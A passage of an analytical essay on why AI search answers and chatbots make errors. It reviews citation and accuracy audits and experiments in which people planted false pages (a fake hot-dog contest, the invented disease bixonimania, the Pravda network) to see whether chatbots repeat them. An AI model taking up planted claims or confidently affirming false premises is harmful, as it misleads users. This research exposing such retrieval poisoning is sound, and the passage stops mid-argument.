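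Ordinary search tends to do better in studies that used a shorter list of results. Agnoli and colleagues compared the pages cited in health Overviews with the top five results. The Overviews' pages scored slightly lower on four of six criteria, such as whether a qualified author or reviewer was identifiable. Overviews also cited more commercial health publishers, such as WebMD, and fewer hospitals and government services. For *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), Grossman, Smith and colleagues ran 11,500 queries in December 2025. They found that Overviews were less likely than ordinary results to use popular, government or educational sites, and more likely to use Google's own. According to *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?* (2026), the site that Overviews cited most for health searches in the United States was YouTube, where hospitals' and amateurs' channels share one domain.

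These results suggest that Overviews avoid much of the social media on a modern results page but choose slightly less authoritative pages than the top few ordinary results. Publishers may contribute to the choice of less authoritative pages by blocking Google's AI crawler. Grossman and colleagues found that Overviews were less likely to cite sites that block it, even though Google could still read them, and they note that reputable publishers often do block it.

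Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the sites cited in an Overview did not appear on the first page of results, so Overviews do not simply summarise that page. Query fan-out could explain this, since a page that ranks low for the user's question may rank first for one of the sub-queries. The extra pages were, if anything, slightly more credible than the rest.

Some of the cited pages may contain claims that a language model invented. *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries* (Kakimov, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that, in searches about subjects such as health and money, Overviews cited AI-generated pages more often than human-written ones, even at the same search rank. If another company's model made up a date and a website published it, an Overview that copies the date faithfully repeats a confabulation. Correcting the page would fix that Overview, but more such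 pages will keep appearing.

### Source quality and fidelity

Xu and colleagues also report that source credibility and claim fidelity are "largely independent", with a correlation of about 0.045, and conclude that better sources alone are unlikely to reduce the number of unsupported claims. They give no margin of error for the correlation and do not say whether they compared individual Overviews or whole topics.

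If the correlation of 0.045 was calculated across more than 7,000 Overviews, it would mean that the credibility of sources and the support for claims are almost unrelated. If it was calculated across the study's 19 topics, it would be compatible with a moderate relationship in either direction. The results by topic do show some sign of a relationship, since the five topics with the best-supported claims (health, politics, science, business and hobbies) are all among the six with the most credible sources.

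An Overview that accurately copies a bad page counts as faithful. So even if faithfulness really is independent of source quality, that doesn't show whether Overviews repeat falsehoods, and it isn't evidence that source quality doesn't matter.

Agnoli and colleagues addressed the question more directly, because they also had GPT-4.1 score each Overview against criteria written by physicians. Scores for accuracy and completeness had almost no correlation (0.01) with how well the citations supported the statements, and Overviews with no citations did about as well as the rest. They suggest that the model may write largely from memory, with little influence from the links, that the pages may be out of date, or that the system may look for citations after it has written the answer.

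The scores do little to distinguish among these possibilities, because 89% of the accuracy points that Overviews lost were for omissions, and a missing warning is neither grounded nor ungrounded. Where physicians had named a specific false or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of Overviews made one. That result is more relevant, but Agnoli and colleagues don't report whether the cited pages made the same claims.

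### What would settle the dispute

All three audits of support start from what an Overview says and check whether the pages it links to support it. Finding out whether Overviews invent their errors or copy them would require starting from the errors. Oumi is well placed to do this because its test already separates right answers from wrong ones. With 9% of answers wrong, there should be up to a few hundred to examine. Someone could read in full every page those answers cite and record whether it contains the same error, the correct answer or neither.

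If Google's account is right, nearly all the wrong answers should fall into the first two groups. A large third group would count against it, but not conclusively, because those errors might appear on pages the model read but did not cite. Google could resolve those cases by releasing the retrieved context for a sample of wrong answers. It could also run the removal and editing tests on the suspect pages.

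Researchers would also have to check whether the supported claims are true, because the copied errors are among them. Xu and colleagues found support for 87,204 claims. If only 3% of those are false, Overviews repeated about 2,600 falsehoods from their sources, which is about the number of claims that a cited page contradicts.

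## What audits of chatbots and research tools show about the cause of errors

Journalists, doctors and computer scientists have audited chatbots and research tools too, mostly to measure how often their answers are wrong. Some of these audits also contain evidence about what caused the errors. In a few, the auditors could see which pages a tool had opened as well as which ones it cited, a record that outsiders don't have for an AI Overview.

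### Identifying a news article

In March 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University published a test of eight tools: ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Perplexity Pro, DeepSeek Search, Copilot, Grok-2, Grok-3 and Gemini. The test, described in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, used ten articles from each of 20 publishers. The researchers gave every tool an excerpt from each article and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in all. They used only excerpts that brought up the original article among the first three results of an ordinary Google search, so a tool with a decent search engine should have found the article.

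The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. They were bad at declining to answer, and the paid versions gave more confident wrong answers than the free ones.

Some tools made up links, which is clearly confabulation because a page is unlikely to have contained an address that never existed. Other wrong answers could have come from repeating a source accurately. The tools sometimes cited syndicated copies of articles, which may carry the republishing site's name and a later date. A tool that repeated these details would get the original publisher and date wrong, and would receive the same score as if it had guessed.

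The test didn't check whether the articles were true, so a tool could get full marks for correctly identifying an article full of mistakes. The 60% is therefore a failure rate for finding and linking articles, and it doesn't show how often the tools give false answers to questions about the news.

### News answers scored for accuracy and sourcing

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested AI assistants on questions that people ask, such as how Donald Trump calculated his tariffs. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions between 24 May and 10 June 2025. ChatGPT was running on GPT-4o and Gemini on Gemini 2.5 Flash, both of which were replaced long ago. Journalists rated 2,709 responses, scoring accuracy and sourcing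 separately.

They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the responses. Sourcing was the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20%. The assistants differed greatly in the first and hardly at all in the second:

| Assistant | Significant sourcing problems | Significant problems of any kind |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 76% |
| ChatGPT | 24% | 36% |
| Copilot | 15% | 37% |
| Perplexity | 15% | 30% |

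A high rate of sourcing problems is poor evidence that an assistant is making things up. Gemini had many more sourcing problems than the other three assistants, but all four had significant accuracy problems in a similar share of their responses, 18% to 22%. Gemini's problems were largely in how it presented its sources. It gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its responses, and in 54% it made claims about its sources that were wrong or that nobody could check, for instance by crediting a broadcaster without linking to it.

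The accuracy problems had three causes: invented material, misread sources and outdated sources. When the BBC asked why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike, Perplexity gave quotations from a union and the city council that the evaluator could not find in the cited articles or anywhere else. Gemini said that US tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to "fentanyl-related items", misreading a White House page that presented the tariffs as punishment for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking. Copilot relied on a 2023 CBC article and said that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined.

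The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion guide to the types of error, lists the NATO answer under out-of-date information. It puts ChatGPT's statement in May 2025 that Francis was the pope in the same category. Francis had died in April, and a page that ChatGPT cited named his successor. Copilot's NATO answer followed an old page, whereas ChatGPT had a current page and probably drew on its training data instead. Replacing the old page would therefore have helped only with Copilot's error.

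Errors that come from outdated pages are also hard to classify. The CBC article was presumably right when it appeared, and a careful reader would take it as a statement about 2023. By that standard, Copilot misread it. If the page had carried no date, the same answer would have been a faithful repetition. The EBU says some errors misrepresented current sources and others came from outdated ones, but it doesn't give the share of each.

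The design probably also reduced copying from false sources. The broadcasters asked each assistant to use the broadcasters' own reporting where possible, chose questions they had covered, and lifted their technical blocks on AI crawlers. An assistant that followed the request read mostly professional journalism, so it probably had fewer false pages to copy than in an ordinary search.

The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, and its own results improved between the two rounds. The share of responses with any significant problem fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, a difference that could be due to chance. The questions may also have been easier the second time, because the organisers had to choose them further in advance and included fewer fast-moving stories. On the other hand, the first round used paid versions of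 some assistants and the second used free ones.

### Medical and legal answers

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, distinguishes three questions about a medical source: whether it exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. SourceCheckup, an automated audit from Stanford, addresses the first two.

Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* describes a program that generates questions like those people post on medical forums and collects each model's answers and sources. The program then checks every statement in each answer against the sources the model provided.

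*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) first tested GPT-4 with and without web search, Claude 2.1, Mistral Medium and Gemini Pro on 1,200 questions. Between 40% and 70% of the web addresses from models without search were valid. GPT-4 with search did not make up addresses, but nearly half of its answers still contained something that their sources did not support. Invented addresses and unsupported statements are evidently different faults, since search eliminated only the first.

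In a later round covering a newer model, GPT-4o with web search, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that about 30% of statements lacked support and nearly half of responses contained at least one such statement (*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*). If the responses were of similar length, around 60% of the statements in the flawed ones were unsupported. Occasional slips would have been spread more evenly, so the pattern is more consistent with whole answers going wrong, perhaps because the model cited an irrelevant page or wrote at length from memory.

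The judge model in the first round agreed with the consensus of three US doctors 88% of the time. If a judge with the same error rate produced the 30% figure, and all its errors ran in one direction, the true figure could be as low as 18% or as high as 42%. Errors in both directions would partly cancel out, so the uncertainty is probably smaller.

None of this establishes how much of the medical advice was false, because SourceCheckup tests only support.

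An older audit of legal research tools did test whether answers were true. In 2024 other researchers at Stanford put more than 200 questions to products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which search databases of cases and statutes. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it stated the law or the facts wrongly, or if it stated them correctly but cited a source that did not support it. The products hallucinated in roughly a sixth to a third of their answers. They have changed a good deal since, so the figures are now of historical interest, but the distinction between false answers and badly sourced ones is still useful.

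In one of the wrong answers, the tool said that US courts judge abortion restrictions by the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. The Supreme Court overruled that 1992 decision in 2022. The decision does set out the standard, so a checker who only compared the answer with its source could easily have passed it. Lawyers marked it wrong because they knew the law had changed.

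### Long research reports

Some tools search for several minutes and then write a report with dozens of citations. *DeepTRACE*, by Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, audited such tools, including the deep research modes of GPT-5, Perplexity, Gemini and You.com, alongside ordinary chatbots with search, using results from August 2025. Of the 303 questions, 168 were on matters of public debate, and experts contributed the other 135 from their own fields.

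For each answer, the program fills in two grids, with a row for every statement and a column for every source. The citation grid records which sources the statement cites, and the support grid records which sources actually back it, according to a judge model. Here are the two grids combined for an answer about Castle Bridge, based on three sources:

| Statement | Local history page | Council minutes | Highways notice |
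|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1913 | Cited, supports | – | – |
| The council approved it in 1928 | Cited | Supports | – |
| It has a weight limit of ten tonnes | – | – | Supports |
| A local engineer designed it | Cited | – | – |

Five of the eight measures come from these grids. One of the three citations is right, so citation accuracy is 1/3. The grid contains three cases of support and the answer cites one of them, so citation thoroughness is also 1/3. No source supports the statement about the engineer, so the share of unsupported statements is 1/4. The other two grid measures are the share of listed sources that the answer never cites and the share that it needs to support its statements. The last three measures are the share of statements relevant to the question and, for debate questions, whether the answer gives only one side and whether it does so with great confidence.

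The grids are better than a simple citation check because they separate a statement with the wrong link, like the one about the council, from a statement that no listed source supports. But the only false statement in the answer, the opening year, is also the only one with a correct citation. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues say they did not evaluate whether the answers were right.

The measured share of relevant statements with no support ranged from 12.5% for GPT-5's deep research mode to 97.5% for Perplexity's. Perplexity's figure is hard to believe. Its reports averaged about 30 statements and six citations, and 58% of the citations were accurate, which is three or four per report. Yet if 97.5% of the relevant statements had no support, only about one report in six would contain a relevant statement that had support. Averages can mislead, and some of the accurate citations may belong to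 statements that the judge considered irrelevant, but these probably don't explain so large a gap. The program also could not read about 15% of web pages, so any claim that relied on one of them would have looked unsupported. The judge's verdicts had a correlation of only 0.62 with human ones.

In long reports, an error can also begin many steps before the final text. A research agent plans a search, reads the results, writes a summary for itself and then plans the next search. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, examined these steps in agents from Google, OpenAI, Perplexity, Qwen, xAI and Salesforce. They reconstructed the steps from what each product showed on screen, although xAI's Grok did not display its plans.

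They sort failures into four categories. A grounding error is a claim that the retrieved pages do not support, or that the agent attributes to the wrong page. In a noise-induced error, the agent finds useful evidence but neglects it. In an intent error, the agent fails to do what the user asked, such as by ignoring the word "full-time" in a search for jobs. In a propagation error, the agent bases a later step on an earlier mistake. For example, an agent might wrongly write in its first summary that Castle Bridge opened in 1941, and then search for the effects of wartime steel shortages on bridge building. The final report could describe the shortages accurately, with good sources, and still be wrong to connect them with the bridge.

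When a claim's own citation doesn't support it, Zhan and colleagues check everything else the agent retrieved. If another page supports the claim, they count it as misattributed, and if none does, they count it as fabricated. Fabricated claims ranged from 9.8% of the total (Perplexity) to 15.1% (Grok), and misattributed claims from 7.5% (OpenAI) to 21.4% (Salesforce). For Perplexity the two rates add up to 22%, on questions chosen for their difficulty. This is another reason to doubt the 97.5% from DeepTRACE, although the two audits tested the product at different times and counted different things.

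This test comes closer than the others to measuring invention because it covers uncited pages. It still overestimates invention, since it counts garbled versions of a page and true statements from the model's memory as fabrication. The rates also do not describe ordinary use. Two other agents had done especially badly on 75 of the 100 questions, and Zhan and colleagues altered the other 25 so that they had no valid answer.

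Propagation affected 0.2% to 1.8% of planned steps, but that figure excludes claims that follow from earlier false claims. In a separate analysis that included these claims, more than 57% of the Google and OpenAI agents' errors that led to others occurred in the first third of the process. This suggests that an auditor who reads only the final report will often see a consequence of the original mistake, though it doesn't show how many errors spread.

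### Right answers that point to the wrong passage

In these audits, it is hard to tell whether a model that gives a bad citation invented the claim or read the right page and then cited the wrong one. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence by supplying the documents to the models. It tested 20 models on 1,897 questions about 711 PDF files, which averaged about 41 pages. Each model had to answer and draw a box around the paragraph, table or image that contained the evidence.

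To find out which evidence mattered, the researchers hid one item at a time from a strong model and labelled the item crucial if the model could no longer answer. They also threw out questions that another model, Qwen3-VL-235B, could answer without any documents.

A response passed the strict test only if the answer was right and the box either covered enough of the crucial evidence or, according to a judge model, contained material that supported the answer. Scores for the answers alone were much higher than for the strict test:

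| Model | Answer score (out of 100) | Passed the strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.1 | 76.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5% |

The answer score gives partial credit, so the gap between the columns does not equal the share of right answers with wrong evidence. Ma and colleagues found that 35% to 52% of failures, depending on the model, were right answers with evidence from the wrong page or the wrong part of a page. If that range holds for GPT-5.4, it gave a right answer but pointed to the wrong place on about 14% to 21% of all questions.

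Most of those answers probably came from the documents, since the researchers had removed questions that a large model could answer from memory. The models then failed to show where they had found the answers. This fits the experiments in which a few added words changed a model's citation but not its answer, and it is a good reason not to treat every bad citation as a sign that the model invented its answer.

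However, giving coordinates on a page is harder than choosing a link. Ma and colleagues attribute only 1% to 5% of failures to badly drawn boxes, but in one of their examples Qwen3-VL-235B answered correctly even though some of its boxes were blank. A model that reads the right paragraph but gets the coordinates badly wrong could appear to have chosen the wrong evidence.

The answer key came from the same documents the models read, so if a PDF had given the wrong opening date for Castle Bridge, that date would have been scored as correct.

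### What each audit can detect

The audits differ most in how they would treat a false statement that a tool had copied accurately from a page:

| Audit | What it tests | Invention and misreading | Accurate copy of a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia Journalism Review | Details of an article | Shows invented links only | Wrong if it concerns those details |
| EBU | Truth and support | Separate in examples, no totals | An accuracy problem |
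| Wu and colleagues | Support | Both count as unsupported | Passes |
| Stanford legal study | Truth and support | Both count as hallucination | Counts as hallucination |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Support | Both count as unsupported | Passes |
| Zhan and colleagues | Support, at every step | Both count as fabrication | Passes |
| Ma and colleagues | Agreement with a document, and location | Both count as a wrong answer | Passes |

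Four of the seven audits count faithful repetition of a bad source as a success. The EBU and the legal researchers would catch it, but their totals combine it with other errors. These audits therefore don't show that chatbots invent more errors than they copy. They report many unsupported claims and hardly any copied errors partly because most of them had no way to count a copied error.

They don't show the opposite either. If nearly all the pages a tool reads are accurate, copying will cause few errors, however often the tool does it. But one result from Zhan and colleagues suggests that copying could be a particular problem when a mistake is widespread. They grouped similar passages and found that, among the groups most relevant to each question, the agents ignored 84% of the small ones and 74% of the large ones. If ten sites repeat a false date and one archive corrects it, the agent may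 be more likely to use the ten. This is a guess, because the researchers didn't test that case.

### An audit that could give each cause its share

The EBU audit already produced much of the material for a better one. The broadcasters saved the text of all 2,709 responses and the addresses of their sources, and about a fifth of the responses, some 540, had significant accuracy problems. For each false claim, two journalists could read all the linked pages and record whether the claim appears in any of them, is a garbled version of something in them, or neither.

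The work would be slow but possible. Participants told the EBU that checking one response could take several hours. If two readers each spent two hours on every response, 540 responses would take about 2,200 hours, or eight hours for each of the 271 journalists who took part in the study. If 30% of the errors were copies, the margin of error would be about four percentage points if the responses were independent, but somewhat wider because they cover only 30 questions.

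Some of the pages will have changed since 2025, so a new audit should save a copy of each page on the day of the test. It should also drop the request to use broadcasters' reporting, because that request keeps bad pages away from the assistant. The auditors would need every page the tool opened, including those it did not cite. For research agents, they should classify each false claim at the step where it first appeared. If an agent copies a false date from a bad page and then writes three paragraphs based on it, the cause is that one page, but an auditor who saw only the final report might count several inventions.

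Outdated pages should have their own category, since they may have been correct when written. Errors that the auditors cannot classify should also have one, because assigning them to one of the three causes would make each cause's share of the errors look more certain than it is.

A match between an answer and a page would still not prove that the tool copied the page. With an open model or a company's help, the auditors could run the editing test on a sample of the apparent copies. If the answer changed along with the page in 90 cases out of 100, they could estimate that about 90% of all the apparent copies were real.

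The share of errors from each cause would also depend on the questions. When asked about a rumour, a tool can find false pages to copy, while it is more likely to invent an answer about a minor fact that few pages mention. The auditors should therefore report the causes separately for each kind of question. Combining the results into one figure for ordinary use would require knowing how often people ask each kind, and the companies hold that information.

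## Whether a system should repeat a source that is wrong

Suppose an answer system looks up when Castle Bridge opened and finds only the local history page, which wrongly gives 1913. The model learned in training that the bridge opened in 1931. It can report the page's date or overrule it from memory. Testing whether the source supports the answer would favor 1913, while testing whether the answer is true would favor 1931, so these tests don't settle which date the system should give.

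### Reporting a source and vouching for it

One side holds that the system should report what it found and name the source. A model can't easily distinguish a false page from a correct page that is newer than its training data, because both contradict what it learned. A model that rejects the page giving 1913 may also reject last week's highways notice that the bridge has closed. ChatGPT made this kind of mistake in the EBU's audit, when it named Francis as pope although a page it cited named his successor. Developers added search to chatbots largely because model memory goes out of date, and a model that answers from memory instead of its sources loses the benefit of search.

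Google has defended AI Overviews in similar terms. When researchers found conspiracy theories in them, a spokesperson replied that the feature, like ordinary search, is meant to find web content that fits what the user typed.

The other side replies that an answer system picks a few pages out of thousands and restates them in its own words at the top of the screen, which implies that they are worth believing. Thomas Germain, the BBC journalist who invented the hot-dog championship, makes this argument in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. When a website's owner claims to be the world's best at something, visitors to the site can see who is talking and suspect bias. In an AI answer, Germain says, "it's the company speaking to you", and few people click through to find out where the claim came from.

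These positions are closer than they look. The argument about newer pages applies to overruling a page from memory, not to doubting it because its author is praising himself, it is ten years old or three other pages disagree with it. A system could judge its sources on such grounds and still accept last week's notice. The difficult cases are those in which the system has only one page and can compare it only with memory, or with nothing.

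### The hot-dog contest

An investigator can test whether a system copies pages it should doubt by publishing a claim that exists nowhere else. If the system then repeats the claim, it must have come from the planted page, either directly or through someone who copied it.

Germain's ranking of hot-dog-eating technology journalists, which he described for the BBC in February 2026, was a test of this kind. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, his page credited him with eating 7.5 hot dogs at the invented championship. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking. Gemini reproduced the page almost word for word in its own app and in AI Overviews. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the ranking.

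The timing also suggests that Google and ChatGPT must have found the page through search, because companies take far longer than a day to train and release a model. Both repeated the page's claim faithfully, and the cause is about as certain as an outsider can establish.

Claude's result is harder to interpret. It may have found the page and rejected its claim, or its search may not have returned the page at all. Repeating a planted falsehood is therefore much stronger evidence about a system than not repeating it. A later attempt by Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider is also hard to interpret. She published an article about a different contest with herself in first place, but the chatbot she tried to fool still named Germain. He suspects this was mainly because several pages now repeated his claim, including his own BBC article, which repeated it to say it was false. If he is right, the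 system treated a correction as a confirmation, but nobody has tested this.

It was also easy to mislead a system about the contest. Hardly anyone had searched for it or written about it, so the system had no better page to find and had learned nothing that contradicted the claim. This doesn't show that one blog post could change an answer about Plato, but some questions that matter more than the contest have the same weakness. Germain found that an AI tool had described a brand of cannabis gummies as "free from side effects", following the company's own claims. He also cites a study of requests for the best product in a category. In about 44% of cases, ChatGPT cited a post in which a company ranked itself first.

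When Gizmodo repeated the hot-dog question later, the answers had changed. Google replied that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. ChatGPT, when asked for the best, gave a list of champions that it presented as hypothetical, headed by the journalist Kara Swisher. It had stopped repeating the bad page, but the example shows that a system that rejects its only source can start making up answers instead.

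### Bixonimania

In 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented a disease called bixonimania, which supposedly turns the eyelids pink after exposure to blue light. They described it in two blog posts and two papers on a preprint server, which hosts research that has not yet been peer reviewed. *Nature* reported the experiment in April 2026.

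The papers contained many warnings, and at least one stated, "This entire paper is made up." One of them, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes its participants as "made-up individuals" and thanks a Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for "its work in advanced trickery". The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, means roughly "lying loser". A specialist would also have noticed that the paper gives the wavelength of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is the range from green to red, and reports results for skin types Q and Z on a scale that runs from I to VI.

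Chatbots presented the disease, bixonimania, as real anyway. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* lists answers from April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Gemini said it was caused by excessive exposure to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched it.

Some of these answers are better evidence of copying than others. If a user asks about bixonimania by name, a chatbot that has never encountered the word could still call it rare and intriguing, which would be confabulation. Gemini's mention of blue light is better evidence because nothing in the name suggests it, though it would be weaker evidence if the user's question had mentioned blue light. The best evidence is that chatbots gave the name to users who had described only their symptoms, since Osmanovic Thunström's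 team invented the name. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she says this happened only after a chatbot had gone through likelier explanations, such as conjunctivitis and allergies.

The earliest answers are more likely to have come from search than from training data, although Osmanovic Thunström presents the experiment as a lesson about training models on large crawls of the web. The first blog post appeared in mid-March 2024, which left only a few weeks for it to enter the training data of a chatbot that described the disease in April. The first paper appeared on 26 April and the second on 6 May. Most answers given in April would therefore have come from the blog posts, so they don't show that a chatbot used the papers despite their warnings. Answers from 2025 could have come from search or from training data. An investigator could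 check which by asking the same model the same question with search switched off.

People missed the warnings too. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (November 2024), Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra reported on 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes. They called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition, linked it to blue light and said research on the mechanism was under way. The peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* published the article and retracted it in March 2026. On 10 April the preprint server withdrew the paper credited to Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep.

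The citation changes what kind of error a chatbot makes. A chatbot that took the disease from the preprint, which states that it is made up, misread its source, much as Google's system misread the satire about eating rocks. One that relied on the *Cureus* article accurately repeated a sincere statement. Closer reading would prevent only the first error, because the article's sentence about bixonimania contains no sign of the hoax. To avoid the second, the system would have to follow the article's reference to the preprint and read that too.

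### The Pravda sites

Germain and Osmanovic Thunström planted their falsehoods to expose a weakness that a network of pro-Russian websites called Pravda may be exploiting by the same method. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, the network has about 150 sites and published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) adds that the sites collect their material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and write nothing original.

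In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. A month earlier, the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, had warned that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at human readers, a tactic the group called "LLM grooming".

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that the explanation is usually a data void, a subject on which good sources have published little. In April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, asking each question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Of the 416 responses, only 21 (5%) supported a false claim and only 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

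They attribute the contrast with NewsGuard's figure partly to its methods. They say that NewsGuard used obscure questions and counted some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. NewsGuard had not published all its questions or its coding scheme.

Their main evidence for data voids is the type of question that brought up Pravda sites:

| Type of question | Responses | Responses citing a Pravda site |
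|---|---|---|
| Broad claims that major outlets had debunked | 96 | 0 |
| Questions from NewsGuard's report | 160 | 14 |
| Narrow claims that closely matched Pravda stories | 160 | 20 |

The pattern is clear, though it rests on only three broad questions. It shows that chatbots cite these sites when they have little else to cite, but it is much weaker evidence against deliberate seeding. Alyukov and colleagues reason that successful grooming would make Pravda links appear across all types of question. That might be true of a campaign that had changed what models learn in training. But a campaign that worked through search would succeed first where it had no competition, which would produce the pattern in this table. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, even uses "LLM grooming" to mean targeting data voids. Lawfare treats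 some chatbot failures as accidental effects of a void and others as results of deliberate seeding.

The overall figures also hide large differences between the four chatbots. Almost all the Pravda links came from Copilot, which gave 104 of the responses, so it must have cited the network in nearly a third of them. Gemini hardly ever cited Pravda but gave 14 of the 21 responses that supported a false claim. Only four of those 21 used a Pravda link to support the falsehood. In the other 17, the chatbot may have used a Pravda page without citing it, learned the claim in training or simply affirmed the claim in the question.

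Alyukov and colleagues think invention is unlikely, because they found no made-up web addresses and because several chatbots supported the same false claims. The second reason is not very persuasive, because the questions were based on those claims, so chatbots that just went along with a question would also agree. Gemini's answers to the same question differed in 17% of comparisons, compared with 3% to 4% for the other three chatbots, which suggests that many of its errors did not come from a source it consistently relied on.

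Maristany de las Casas also found few links to the Pravda network, only two in 300 responses from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in five languages. But 18% of the responses cited some outlet attributed to the Russian state. The share was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. A response can cite such an outlet without repeating a falsehood, and a question about what Russia claims may call for a Russian source. Still, the increase suggests that users' questions partly determine which sources they get.

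Results from different months may also conflict because new sources can fill a data void. A chatbot may find little about an obscure rumour until an organisation such as NewsGuard publishes a report on it. UTS (2025) describes an informal test in which ChatGPT and Copilot called two of the claims NewsGuard had tested false and linked to fact-checks. One was that Ukraine's president had banned Truth Social.

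The dispute is therefore partly about motive and partly about mechanism. There is good evidence that the network publishes falsehoods on an enormous scale and that chatbots sometimes cite it where better pages are scarce, but much less evidence that it has changed what models learn in training. Motive is less important than it may seem in deciding whether to repeat a page, because a system whose only source is a bad page has the same problem whether or not someone put the page there for it to find.

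### Conspiracy theories in AI Overviews

A similar difference between well-covered and poorly covered subjects appears in an Australian study of AI Overviews. *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, by Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam, describes a week of searches from January 2026 on two conspiracy theories. The chemtrails theory, which dates from the 1990s, holds that the trails behind aircraft are part of a programme to modify the weather. The newer theory holds that 15-minute cities, an urban planning idea, are a plan to monitor and control residents. For each, the researchers compared ordinary searches with ones a believer might type, such as "15 minute city segregation".

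Most Overviews for the believers' searches rejected the theories, but often with little more than a statement that they were misinformation. On 15-minute cities, 12.5% of Overviews presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. One stated that critics' backlash focused on control, "blurring the lines between convenience and surveillance".

That sentence would be hard to fault in an audit of support, because critics do say such things and the Overview attributes the worry to them. But it fails to mention that the alleged plan doesn't exist. Google's answer, that Overviews match web content to the user's words, explains how this happens but is a weak defence of it, because the best match for a search in a believer's vocabulary may well be a page by another believer.

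The results for chemtrails were better, and Kasianenko and colleagues take this as a sign that Google can build effective safeguards when it chooses to. Google did demote some chemtrail results after criticism in 2015. But the chemtrail theory is also older and has been debunked for decades, so the Overviews may have had better pages to draw on. Because the two theories differ in both respects, the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

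### When a page contradicts what the model knows

Lacking information about who won an imaginary contest is hardly a flaw in a model. Laboratory tests cover the opposite case, in which a model can give the right answer unaided but is then shown a wrong one.

ClashEval, a benchmark that Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou published in 2024, was an early large test of this. The researchers collected more than 1,200 questions in six areas, including drug doses, sports records and recent news, each with a document that contained the answer. They first asked each model the questions without the documents, to see what it would answer from its training alone. Then they changed the answers in the documents, from slightly wrong to absurd, and asked again with the altered documents included. A drug dose, for example, might become anything from a tenth of the true value to ten times as much.

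The six models, which included GPT-4o, replaced a correct answer with the document's false one more than 60% of the time. This happened less often when the false value was further from the truth, and more often when the models had low confidence in their original answer. The models are long out of date, but the editing test by Abbas and colleagues showed a similar effect of distance from the truth in 2026.

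Doubting implausible values is sensible, but it catches few of the errors that answer systems are most likely to meet. A date with two swapped digits is usually plausible, while accurate information can be surprising, especially news. A model that judges a page by how far it departs from memory will tend to accept the wrong date of 1913 for Castle Bridge and may reject a report that the bridge collapsed this morning.

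A better method would be to consider where a claim comes from. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Wan, Wallace and Klein gave models web pages that disagreed about contentious questions. The models relied heavily on how relevant a page was to the question and largely ignored features that people value, such as scientific references. This would help explain the hot-dog answers, since Germain's page was highly relevant to the question.

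Mahmud Omar, who studies medical AI, found in more recent tests of 20 models that they accepted false medical statements more readily when the text looked clinical. He attributed this to text that "looks professional and written as a doctor writes", in a remark to *Nature* reprinted in *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*. Trusting a hospital note more than a forum post is generally reasonable, but the models judged the note by its appearance, which anyone can imitate.

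*DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) observes that sources disagree for different reasons, and that each reason calls for a different response. If one page is outdated, the system should give the newer information. If experts hold different opinions, it should report them neutrally. If one page contains misinformation, it should give the correct answer and disregard that page. The models tested often handled such conflicts badly, but did significantly better when the prompt told them to identify the type of conflict before answering.

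### What scepticism costs

Even a model that weighs its sources well will sometimes reject an accurate page. Suppose an answer system finds a page that contradicts its memory on each of 1,000 questions. The page is right in 900 cases, because the world has changed or the model learned something wrong, and memory is right in the other 100. Whenever the model rejects a page, it answers from memory.

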